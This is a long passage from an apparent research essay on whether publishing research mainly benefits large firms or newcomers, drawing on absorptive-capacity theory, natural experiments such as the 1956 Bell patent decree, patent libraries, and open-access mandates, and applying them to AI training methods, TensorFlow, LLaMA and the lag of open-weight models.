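Graduates may matter more than papers because some of what researchers know is tacit know-how that papers do not fully record. A researcher may remember which versions of a method failed, or recognise early that an experiment is going wrong. Bessen argues in *The Two Faces of Innovation* that putting technical knowledge into a standard, easily communicated form is worthwhile only once the technology is sufficiently developed. If so, readers need experienced users' help most with the newest methods.

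A paper can reach every firm at once, but a graduate can work full-time for only one. If a new method depends heavily on tacit knowledge, publication may do less to spread it than the labour market. Skilled people tend to go where other skilled people already are. Aghion and Jaravel describe a study of American states in which education for research raised growth most in states near the technological frontier. Migration from less advanced states accounted for nearly 40% of the effect. If publishing helps leading AI firms recruit, as Bostrom suggested, it can strengthen the same pattern.

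Hiring cannot fully replace a firm's own experience. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate, particularly in product and process development. Newcomers need to learn the firm's routines, needs and outside contacts, much of which is unwritten. They also need colleagues who can understand them. If one specialist follows outside research for a whole team, the team can use only what its other members know enough to understand. A firm with few researchers may therefore gain less from hiring an expert than a firm with many, which fits the 2023 finding that frontier companies benefited more from PhD graduates than followers did.

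Evidence on spillovers between individual scientists is mixed. Aghion and Jaravel describe a study in which the early deaths of leading biomedical scientists revealed large spillovers to their collaborators. When Nazi Germany expelled Jewish scientists from its universities, their colleagues' productivity did not fall, but their PhD students' did. The arrival of Russian mathematicians in the United States in the 1990s mainly crowded out American ones. Aghion and Jaravel suggest that the results may conflict partly because none of the studies accounted for each researcher's ability to learn from others. The loss to PhD students at least suggests that close training passes on something that ordinary contact does not.

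Hsu, Hsu and Zhou (2016), in *Industry University Collaboration*, found that firms that collaborated more with universities produced more and better patents, and attributed this to both acquiring knowledge and recruiting talent. Audretsch and colleagues, in *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover of innovation*, found that firms needed substantial capabilities to use knowledge from other industries, but might benefit from local knowledge within their own industry while doing very little research themselves. A small AI company in a city full of AI researchers could therefore absorb more knowledge than you would expect from its research budget.

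### The advantage of using a finding first

A firm may understand a paper perfectly and still earn little from it, because competitors can use it too. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found in *First-Mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* that the average private return to using public science was small, especially in crowded technical fields. The first firm to use a piece of science gained more, partly because it could obtain broader patents than later firms. Firms that took part in scientific research were much more likely to be first, particularly with science relevant to them.

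This adds timing to Cohen and Levinthal's model, in which z measures how much a firm learns but not whether it learns before its rivals. A firm's own researchers may help it spot a useful result sooner, even if every competitor could eventually understand it. Finding the result also takes effort. Dreyfus adds the cost of searching to the model and finds that search and research each make the other more worthwhile.

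In AI, broader patents would probably explain less of the advantage of being first. Releasing a better product a few months early might have a similar effect, but the study does not measure that.

### Whether the richest firm gains most

None of this evidence shows that the richest firm gains most. Wealth matters in the model only if the firm spends it on relevant research. A company with $10 billion in sales that spends 1% of that on research spends $100 million, as does a company with $200 million in sales that spends half. If their research is in the same field and equally good, they have the same absorptive capacity. The larger company would still gain more from a method that saved both the same percentage of sales, but only because it could apply the method more widely.

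Cohen and Levinthal measured research relative to sales, which removes much of the effect of size, so their results are about research-intensive firms, which may be small. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found that firms that took part in research were more often first, and a specialised startup can take part too. Neither result compares firms by wealth. A large company may have more people reading papers but take longer to agree on using one.

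Diminishing returns would also limit the largest firm's advantage, though Cohen and Levinthal assumed diminishing returns without measuring them. In the two-firm example, one more unit of research raises γ about six times as much at the smaller firm as at the larger one. Aghion and Jaravel suggest, as a possibility for others to test, that research may do more for learning in small firms than in large ones. This would partly offset the smaller spillovers that Bloom and colleagues found from small firms' own research.

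The opposite may be true at low levels of research, where a firm might need several specialists before it can use a difficult paper at all. Cohen and Levinthal allowed for such a threshold in their statistical work, and *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity* proposes a non-linear relationship between a country's absorptive capacity and its distance from the frontier. If γ equals M²/(M² + 2,500), for example, it rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as M grows. Of 100 units of newly published knowledge, the firm with research of 100 would now absorb 80, and the firm with research of 10 would absorb about 4. The larger firm would gain 21 times as much from ten times the research, so publication could widen the relative gap between the firms as well as the absolute gap.

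A follower with research of 50 would absorb 50 units, or 1 unit for each unit of its own research, compared with 0.8 for the largest firm and 0.4 for the smallest. On this curve, the follower gains most in proportion to its research. The largest firm would gain even less if it had already made the same discovery in private.

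## When disclosure has helped small firms and newcomers

Large firms do not always gain the most when knowledge becomes easier to use. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event makes one body of knowledge more accessible but leaves similar knowledge unchanged, so economists can compare how people used each. Five such experiments concern Bell Labs' patents, American patent libraries, human gene sequences, genetically engineered mice and medical journal articles. Easier access led to more follow-on work in all five, but only some of the results show that small firms or newcomers did that work.

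### The patents that Bell had to license

In the 1950s, the Bell System provided most American telephone service. Its parent company, AT&T, controlled the local telephone companies, the manufacturer Western Electric, and Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. The US government sued in 1949 to break up the group, alleging that it shut rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. A consent decree settled the case in January 1956. It left Bell intact but barred it from any business other than telecommunications and required it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge. Bell had been charging licensees between 1% and 6% of the sales price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in return.

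Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured follow-on invention by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Other companies cited both groups at almost the same rate until 1954. They began citing Bell's patents more often in 1955, by which time they could have known that free licensing was coming, and continued to do so until about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over that period, they cited Bell's patents 17% more than they otherwise would have, which amounts to about 1,000 extra citations if the effect was the same for all the freed patents.

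Newcomers accounted for about 70% of the increase, though they made only a third of all citations to Bell's patents. Watzinger and colleagues counted a company or individual inventor as young and small if it had first filed for a patent less than ten years before citing Bell's and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. This group's citations rose by 32%, while everyone else's rose by about 6%, too little to distinguish from no change. Newcomers therefore gained more in both absolute and relative terms, the opposite of what the argument about concentrated capacity predicts.

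General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements, and their citations of those patents did not rise. This is evidence against the explanation that Bell's technologies happened to become more promising in 1955, because these companies should then have cited them more too. Nor does the increase seem to come from researchers who left Bell and took their knowledge to new firms. Former Bell inventors and their collaborators cited Bell's patents less after the decree, so the increase came from people with no connection to the company.

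The size of the effect is less certain than who benefited. An earlier version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, estimated a 7% increase in citations, but it also found that the gains went to young and small firms.

The decree gave people permission to use patented inventions that were already public. Large companies could often get permission by trading patents, but startups with few patents had little to trade, so the decree removed an obstacle that mainly affected small firms. This is compatible with Cohen and Levinthal's model, since the newcomers may already have had the skill to use Bell's inventions.

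Bell had already opened up the transistor in April 1952, when it held a nine-day symposium for representatives of 40 companies, including a visit to the factory where Western Electric made transistors. Thirty companies then bought licences on standard terms, paying $25,000 in advance (about $220,000 in 2017 dollars). Watzinger and colleagues estimate that citations to patents by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators rose by 52%, but they warn against taking that number at face value because the invention has no close comparison. Abolishing the royalties under the 1956 decree had little further effect, so the price of a transistor licence seems to have mattered less than being able to get one.

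Bell's teaching may have mattered too. Foreign companies could also use Bell's patents for free after 1956, but they did not receive its technical assistance and responded less than American companies did. Neither comparison isolates the value of the teaching, but we would expect both results if some of Bell's know-how was tacit.

### Why the telephone industry was different

About 42% of the freed patents were mainly useful for making telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was meant to open up. Yet almost all the extra citations came from inventions unrelated to telecommunications. Young and small firms cited each Bell patent about 0.011 more times a year in inventions outside the industry and 0.003 more times in inventions within it, and the second increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

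The obstacle was a lack of customers. Watzinger and colleagues explain in a summary of their research that Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. A rival that used Bell's patents to design a better telephone would have had almost nobody to sell it to. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product. Bell's own patenting in telecommunications showed no sign of slowing, so it seems unlikely that the field had run out of good ideas, another explanation that Watzinger and colleagues considered.

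The government broke up the Bell System in 1984 and made its operating companies independent. They then started buying equipment from outside suppliers, according to ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023). *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19% after the breakup, mostly because of companies unrelated to Bell. Bell Labs produced about 100 fewer patents a year. The breakup changed much more than who could sell to the operating companies, so it is a less precise test than the 1956 decree. Still, the two episodes together are good evidence that free knowledge does little for newcomers while an incumbent controls the customers.

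Conditions outside telecommunications were unusually favourable. The decree kept Bell out of those industries, so a startup could use Bell's patents without having to compete with Bell, and it could patent its own improvements. In narrow fields where the decree had freed at least one patent, other companies' patenting between 1955 and 1960 was about 25% higher than expected. The increase was 38% for young and small firms and 18% for the rest. Patenting in these fields stayed higher after the Bell patents expired.

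### Making public knowledge easier to find

Before the internet, people could search the full text and drawings of American patents only at the Patent Office in Washington or a few designated libraries. Between 1975 and 1997, the office expanded this network until every state had a patent library. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) compared patenting within 15 miles of 45 of the new libraries with patenting around 267 libraries in the same states that held government documents but not patents. After a patent library opened, inventors nearby filed 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents, an increase of 18%. Other comparison groups gave estimates from 8% to 20%. There was no clear effect beyond 15 miles.

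Libraries had to apply to join, so the results would be misleading if librarians tended to apply just before a local boom. To address this, Furman and colleagues also compared areas that had just received a patent library with areas that would receive one later. The table shows the extra patents per 100,000 residents under each method. Small firms are those with 20 or fewer patents before the library opened.

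| | Compared with other libraries | Compared with future patent libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | +1.7 (18%) | +1.6 (22%) |
| Large firms | +1.5 (18%) | +0.6 (7%, not significant) |

Small and large firms gained about equally from the libraries in the main comparison, but only small firms clearly gained in the stricter one. Older firms gained more patents than young ones in the main comparison (1.8 against 1.4 per 100,000 residents), but young firms had the larger percentage increase (23% against 16%). The evidence that the libraries favoured small firms is therefore weaker than in the Bell case, though the libraries did not mainly help large firms either.

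A small firm had more to gain from a local library because the alternatives were travelling to a complete collection or paying a patent agent. But established firms can also make very good use of other people's patents. Furman and colleagues describe how Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic and was close to giving up in 1980. While reading patents in Washington, its chemists found one from a Yugoslav company, Pliva, for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version within six months of the publication of Pliva's, and later licensed the drug from Pliva. Annual sales of the drug, Zithromax, peaked at $2 billion. Pfizer's failed research had probably prepared its chemists to recognise what they had found, and its size helped it to sell the drug.

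The libraries had the largest effect in chemistry. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry but only 3 in electrical engineering. A chemical patent can show the exact structure of a molecule, while patents in other fields often leave more for the reader to work out. The wording of new patents also suggests that inventors learned from what they read. More than half of the increase in patents came from those containing a word that was new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country. In a 2018 working paper version of the study, Furman and colleagues found that the benefit of a new library disappeared once the internet arrived.

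Journal subscriptions create a similar obstacle. In 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required researchers it funded to make their articles free online, which raised the share that were free by 50 percentage points. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, searched the text of patents for references to scientific articles and found that patents cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often after the change. Patents did not cite other research more often. Academics' citations to the funded articles did not change either, probably because most academics could already read the articles through their universities.

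Probst, Lohmann and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development*. When the US Department of Energy required its 17 national laboratories to publish without a paywall, patents used the affected articles 42% more. These averages show that inventors gained from free access, but they cannot show whether small companies gained more than large ones.

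### Sharing data and materials

Some discoveries are useful only to people who can also get the data or physical materials behind them. Between 1999 and 2001, the company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. The public project posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera let anyone view its data from 2001, but companies had to pay substantial fees to use it and had to negotiate a licence for any product they developed from it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had done this for all of them.

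Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on the possible effects of each Celera gene and 2.1 on those of each other gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Celera's genes may have been less promising from the start, so Williams also checked whether research on the same gene increased once the restrictions ended, and whether genes Celera held for longer had less follow-on work. Williams concluded that the restrictions had reduced research and product development by about 20% to 30%. Everyone had known the restrictions would be short, but their effects were still visible six years after they ended.

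Other laboratories can use a gene sequence directly, and Williams cites evidence that turning a known link between a gene and a disease into a test may take only weeks or months. Both facts make it easier for small organisations to use the data. But the organisations offering tests included Quest Diagnostics, a large company, as well as academic medical centres. The Celera case shows that open data increased total use, but not that small firms gained most. It also does not show that Celera should have been kept from competing to sequence the genome, because its entry may have sped up the work.

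Academics benefited when NIH agreements in the late 1990s made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for them to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research that built on papers about these mice with research that built on papers about mice the agreements did not cover. According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations to the affected papers rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others. The published version reports that new researchers entered the field, that scientists explored a wider range of topics, and that the creation of new engineered mice did not fall.

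A laboratory that had read about an engineered mouse but could not obtain it would have had to recreate it. The closest equivalent to the mouse in AI is a set of downloadable model weights, such as Meta's LLaMA.

### A checklist for AI research

These cases suggest five questions to ask before assuming that publishing a piece of AI research will help a wide range of people.

1. **Does the release remove an obstacle that mainly affects outsiders?** Free licences helped startups with no patents to trade, and open access helped inventors without a university library.
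2. **Could a competent stranger use it from what is written down?** Patent libraries had the most effect in chemistry, where patents describe inventions most completely. If the method depends on tacit knowledge, the publisher may need to teach it, as Bell did with the transistor.
3. **Does it come with whatever the reader cannot easily recreate?** For biologists this was the mouse or the gene sequence. In AI it could be model weights, a dataset or working code.
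4. **Can a small team afford to apply it?** The cost includes testing whether the method works in the team's own system, as well as running it afterwards.
5. **Can a newcomer reach customers without the incumbent's permission?** Bell's patents did little for newcomers in the telephone industry because the answer was no.

The Bell case suggests that a "no" to the last question can outweigh favourable answers to the others, at least for firms that hope to sell a product. An academic who only wants to study a model can ignore that question. Missing instructions are a less serious problem, since a skilled team can sometimes work out the details itself.

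Suppose a university group publishes a way to adapt a small open-weight model to summarise medical records. It releases the code and the adapted weights under a permissive licence, and the method runs on one rented chip. Many small companies could use it, provided hospitals can buy from them. If the main supplier of hospital record systems blocks other companies' software, that supplier may get most of the benefit.

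Suppose a group publishes a method that cuts the cost of training by 20%, but only in runs using at least 50,000 chips. Even if the paper is free and clear and the licence lets anyone use the method, only a few developers could apply it, so they would receive nearly all of the direct benefit. Other people would gain only if those developers lowered their prices or released better models.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

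All five experiments measured what happened when already disclosed knowledge became easier to find or use, so none compares publication with secrecy. Bell's patents were public before 1956, anyone could view Celera's data, and subscribers could read the medical articles. AI papers are usually free to read from the start, so the field already has most of the gain from removing paywalls and travel costs. But when a developer decides not to reveal a new training method, often nobody outside the company learns about it.

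Furman and colleagues describe a study by Gross of American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War. Other inventors were less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for longer, and terms from secret chemical patents were less likely to appear in product catalogues. Secrecy seems to have slowed the use of these inventions, which supports publication in general but does not show that it favours newcomers.

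Cost is a more serious difference. In 1952, a company could license the transistor for the equivalent of $220,000, although manufacturing it cost more. A laboratory could develop some genetic tests within months. Frontier AI developers have computing power equivalent to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips or more. The experiments are therefore a better guide to AI research that works on small models than to methods for training the largest ones.

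The AI market also differs from the Bell case in two ways. Bell controlled nearly all of its customers' purchases, but no frontier developer does, so a newcomer with a good model can usually find a buyer. However, frontier developers, unlike Bell, face no court order keeping them out of neighbouring industries. If a startup uses published research to build a successful legal or medical product, a frontier developer can launch a competing one, perhaps through software that customers already use.

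Finally, Bell had little reason to cut its research in response. Regulators set its profits according to its investment, and the decree still let it charge reasonable royalties on later patents. It kept spending roughly the same share of its revenue on research, though it moved more of that work into telecommunications. An AI developer that loses customers because of what it publishes can stop publishing, or release only the results least useful to its rivals.

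## Turning an AI paper into a working system

A company that reads about a better way to train AI models still has to make the method work with its own data and computers, and then find customers for the result. The difficulty depends partly on which stage of training the paper concerns. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection, is the expensive stage. GPT-3 took about $4.6 million of compute to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly took up to $100 million in 2023, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, often needs only 10,000 to 100,000 examples and costs a fraction as much, according to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025). Many more organisations can therefore use a paper about fine-tuning than one about pre-training.

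Engineers also have to spread the training across many chips without leaving them idle, and to find settings that the paper may not give. With the wrong settings, a method may not work at all. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, using an older training procedure called SGD with more than 128 examples at a time. Another group had found settings that made SGD almost as good as the usual procedure. A team that tried SGD once with the wrong settings would probably have given up on it.

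Data may be a smaller obstacle than it seems for general-purpose models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text differed by no more than a factor of three in how efficiently models learned from them, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. Good data is scarcer and matters more in specialised fields, so a hospital or a bank may have an advantage over an AI developer there.

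Developers have also stopped publishing many details about their models. In 2019, OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 included almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues say advances in training now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

### The access effect and the performance effect

When a new method makes training more efficient, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the best-resourced developers can go further than before, which they call the performance effect. The distinction comes from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to data. If a system can learn from fewer examples,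 organisations with little data can build systems that used to require more, and organisations with a lot of data can build better ones.

Pilz and colleagues write the performance that a developer can reach as:

p = f(h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on training compute, h converts money into computing operations, and f converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve h and better methods improve f. Both have improved quickly. Training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

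Suppose a large firm has 100 units of compute and a small firm has 1. A new method that triples efficiency raises their effective compute to 300 and 3, the amounts they would have needed to get the same results with the old method. A different method might improve efficiency tenfold in large training runs but only twofold in small ones. Suppose also that returns to compute diminish, as they usually do, so that a model's score rises by 10 points each time effective compute grows tenfold.

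| | Large firm's effective compute (score) | Small firm's effective compute (score) | Ratio of compute | Large firm's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 (20) | 1 (0) | 100 | 20 |
| Threefold gain for both | 300 (24.8) | 3 (4.8) | 100 | 20 |
| Tenfold gain for large, twofold for small | 1,000 (30) | 2 (3) | 500 | 27 |

If both firms become three times as efficient, the small firm can train models that used to take three times its budget, and the large firm's lead in points stays the same. With the method that favours large runs, the small firm still improves, but it falls further behind on every measure in the table. It also takes longer to reach the large firm's original score. If neither firm bought more chips, this would take about 4.2 years if the small firm's efficiency tripled every year, and 6.6 years if it only doubled.

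The value of the large firm's lead depends on what the system is used for. Suppose customers get no benefit from a score above 22. The threefold method then adds 2 useful points for the large firm and 4.8 for the small one, and the useful lead shrinks from 20 points to 17.2. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits. Software has done this with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so later advances mostly helped others catch up. In financial trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, a slightly better system may win nearly everything. A published method could therefore help smaller firms catch up in invoice-sorting software but strengthen the leader in share-trading software.

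This simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone can use each new method equally well, and that developers can use only AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods to themselves, and both widen the gap. But when a developer releases a model's weights, others can skip the expensive training.

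### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether better methods help large and small developers equally. They started from an earlier estimate that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find where this gain came from, they removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute.

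The improvements also produced a smaller gain together than their separate gains would predict. A small modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language network before the transformer, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times. A developer that already uses many improvements may therefore gain less from adding another than the published figure. That would slightly favour followers, which have more improvements left to adopt.

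The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend suggests that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone would account for a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

A correction to published training guidance also helped large developers most. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published the Kaplan scaling laws, a guide to dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. The guide gave too little weight to data, partly because the experiments behind it were small. DeepMind published a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, in 2022. The two rules give similar results at the scales tested in 2020, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newer one was 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scale. This estimate assumes that developers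 had been following the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain from better methods at 2023 scale. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction contribute 88% of it, measured logarithmically. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the 2023 scale, the gain might be only 20-fold. Ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would give a 32-fold gain. Small developers may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from a decade of better methods.

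This strongly supports the idea that published methods can favour those with the most resources, but the evidence comes mostly from two advances. Most improvements since 2017 helped about equally at every scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the typical method paper is closer to the threefold example than to the tenfold one. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation, which turns a small error in the trend into a large one. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might shrink the difference. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and other methods that have become important since 2023.

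If some methods work well only at scale, they may look unimpressive in any test a small developer can afford, and the developer may reasonably ignore the paper. For this kind of research, even the first part of absorptive capacity, recognising what is valuable, takes compute as well as expertise.

### Who gained from the transformer

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. According to the estimates above, it would have been worth most to whoever had the most compute, and Google had a lot. If capacity alone decided who gained, Google should have moved further ahead.

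Google's rivals gained enormously from its transformer paper. When it came out, OpenAI was less than two years old and Anthropic did not yet exist. The first transformers now called large language models appeared in 2019, and Habibi lists OpenAI's GPT-2, Facebook's BART and Google's own T5 among them. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the top models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored within about three points of one another on an index that combines many tests.

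These companies fit Shevlane and Dafoe's description of readers who are capable enough to use a discovery but had not made it themselves. They still had to raise very large sums to train transformers at scale, so the paper changed who was at the frontier but did not open it to everyone. No one can say how much of this change was due to publication, because rivals could also learn from the researchers who wrote the paper, several of whom left Google to start other companies, and another group might have found a similar design a year or two later.

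### TensorFlow and firms that already had AI staff

In November 2015, Google also gave away TensorFlow, the software it used to build neural networks. The release surprised people who had expected the company to protect the software, and Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, used that surprise to study which other firms gained. Rock used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many AI skills each publicly traded company's employees had, then compared changes in the market value of companies with more and fewer of these skills.

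Companies that already had AI staff gained the most. Among them, each additional 1% of exposure to AI skills was associated with about $11 million more in market value after the release. But their productivity did not change measurably between 2014 and 2017.

Rock argues that TensorFlow made AI skills easier to learn. More people would acquire them, so employers could expect to hire AI engineers more cheaply. Companies that had already collected data and reorganised their work around AI could then profit more from those investments, which made the investments more valuable. In the same way, a sudden supply of trained pilots would raise the value of an airline that owned planes but do little for one that owned none.

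More generally, this suggests that openness can help established firms by making what they already own more valuable. When a release makes one ingredient of an AI product cheap, the owners of the ingredients that are still scarce gain, even if they do nothing new. TensorFlow supplied tools and, indirectly, skills, so firms with data and projects benefited.

Market value reflects what investors expect, and investors were becoming more excited about AI in these years anyway. Rock found no similar jump for other technical skills after TensorFlow's release, which makes a general technology boom a less likely explanation. The data cover only listed companies, so they leave out startups that began with TensorFlow and workers who learned a valuable skill more easily. The study shows that incumbents with the right assets gained, but not whether they gained more than newcomers did.

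### LLaMA and researchers without a training budget

Releasing a model's weights gives small groups the result of pre-training, which is the part they can least afford. Meta introduced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and made its weights available to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Habibi measured the response on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study, which excluded Meta's employees, compared about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for papers about language models with about 4,800 who had contributed to popular software unrelated to AI.

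The language-model researchers became less active in the week after the release, perhaps because they were trying out the model, but then became much more active. Habibi estimates an increase of 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. The lower estimates come from the 17 days before OpenAI released GPT-4, since that release might also have increased activity.

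Total activity rose among both academics and company researchers, but contributions to public code clearly rose only among academics. Companies may have used LLaMA in private projects and shared little of what they learned. If so, some of the benefit of openness went to firms that gave little back.

Habibi is cautious about attributing the increase to the release, because the researchers' activity was already growing beforehand, early 2023 was unusually busy for the field, and the data do not show who used LLaMA. More activity on GitHub also does not necessarily mean more useful results. Even so, the timing and size of the increase make it likely that access to the weights let more people do research, as access to engineered mice did in biology.

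### Hiring people who know how

If developers leave important details out of their papers, other firms can still learn them by hiring the developers' staff. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used 460 million job records to track AI workers moving between about 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. They found that a company's productivity rose when it hired from companies that had invested more in AI.

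AI spillovers totaled about 0.5% of output, compared with the 2% to 3% that earlier studies had found for information technology in general. But AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce in the data, while IT workers had been about 2%. Wang and colleagues estimate that spillovers per AI worker were two to three times as large as those per IT worker.

Companies gained from hiring people who had worked in "flat" organisations, which have few layers of management, or "lean" ones, which develop products through quick experiments. Hiring from other companies brought little or no benefit. In an analysis that included both traits, only flatness still had a clear effect. Employees from flat and lean companies had a wider range of duties, and Wang and colleagues suggest this taught them how to make AI work in practice as well as how to build models.

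These findings are about workers' previous employers, so they do not show that flat or lean companies are better at absorbing AI knowledge. A large, hierarchical company can hire from a startup as easily as another startup can, and it can often pay more. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages worth between $200 million and $500 million. People from flat and lean companies also got larger pay rises when they moved, so the workers kept part of the benefit.

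There is reasonable evidence that hiring caused the gains. Wang and colleagues also found gains when they estimated the effect using differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which restrict workers from joining rivals. This makes it less likely that the results only reflect successful companies hiring more AI workers from good employers. However, most companies in the sample use AI and do not develop frontier models, so the size of the effect may be quite different in frontier laboratories.

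Researchers who write papers together can also share knowledge that the papers leave out. *The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 Chinese regions between 2006 and 2020. A region applied for more AI patents when its researchers wrote papers with researchers in regions that patented more. But nearly all of the benefit went to regions where private Chinese companies, rather than state-owned or foreign ones, did most of the high-tech research. Two regions with equal research budgets and equally good contacts could therefore gain very different amounts. Patents measure only part of what a region learns, but the result suggests that research spending shouldn't be treated as the same thing as absorptive capacity.

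### How far behind the followers are

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives some idea of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older model. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

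Other tests mostly give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. On hacking and other cyber skills, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months in October 2026. These may all be underestimates, because leading developers do not always release their best models. A range of about four to ten months seems fair.

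The difference in compute is much larger than a lag of a few months would suggest. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and its estimates of the computing operations used in training. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Weights | Released | Score | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 126 | 21 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 133 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
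| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 150 | 66 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored higher with less than a sixth of the compute. This is a good example of the access effect, and the saving is about what steady progress in methods would produce. The 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues started from implies that efficiency rises about 2.8-fold a year, or roughly sixfold over 21 months.

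Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. Efficiency gains of 2.8-fold a year would explain only about a 1.6-fold reduction in that time. The estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong, or Moonshot may have tuned its model to public tests. Followers can also train on answers from the leader's model and skip experiments that the leader had to pay for. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that followers learn from papers, though it does show that they learn quickly.

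An organisation that has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. A small company would probably have to rent access from a cloud provider, so some of its spending would go to large firms. The biggest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, so they are well placed to sell this access.

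Followers can come close to the leaders in capability and still earn little, and price does not seem to be the reason. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) describes Nagle's research with Daniel Yue on OpenRouter, a service that offers customers many models. Closed models dominated, although they cost six times as much on average and open models often reached at least 90% of their performance. Some customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and did better on standard tests.

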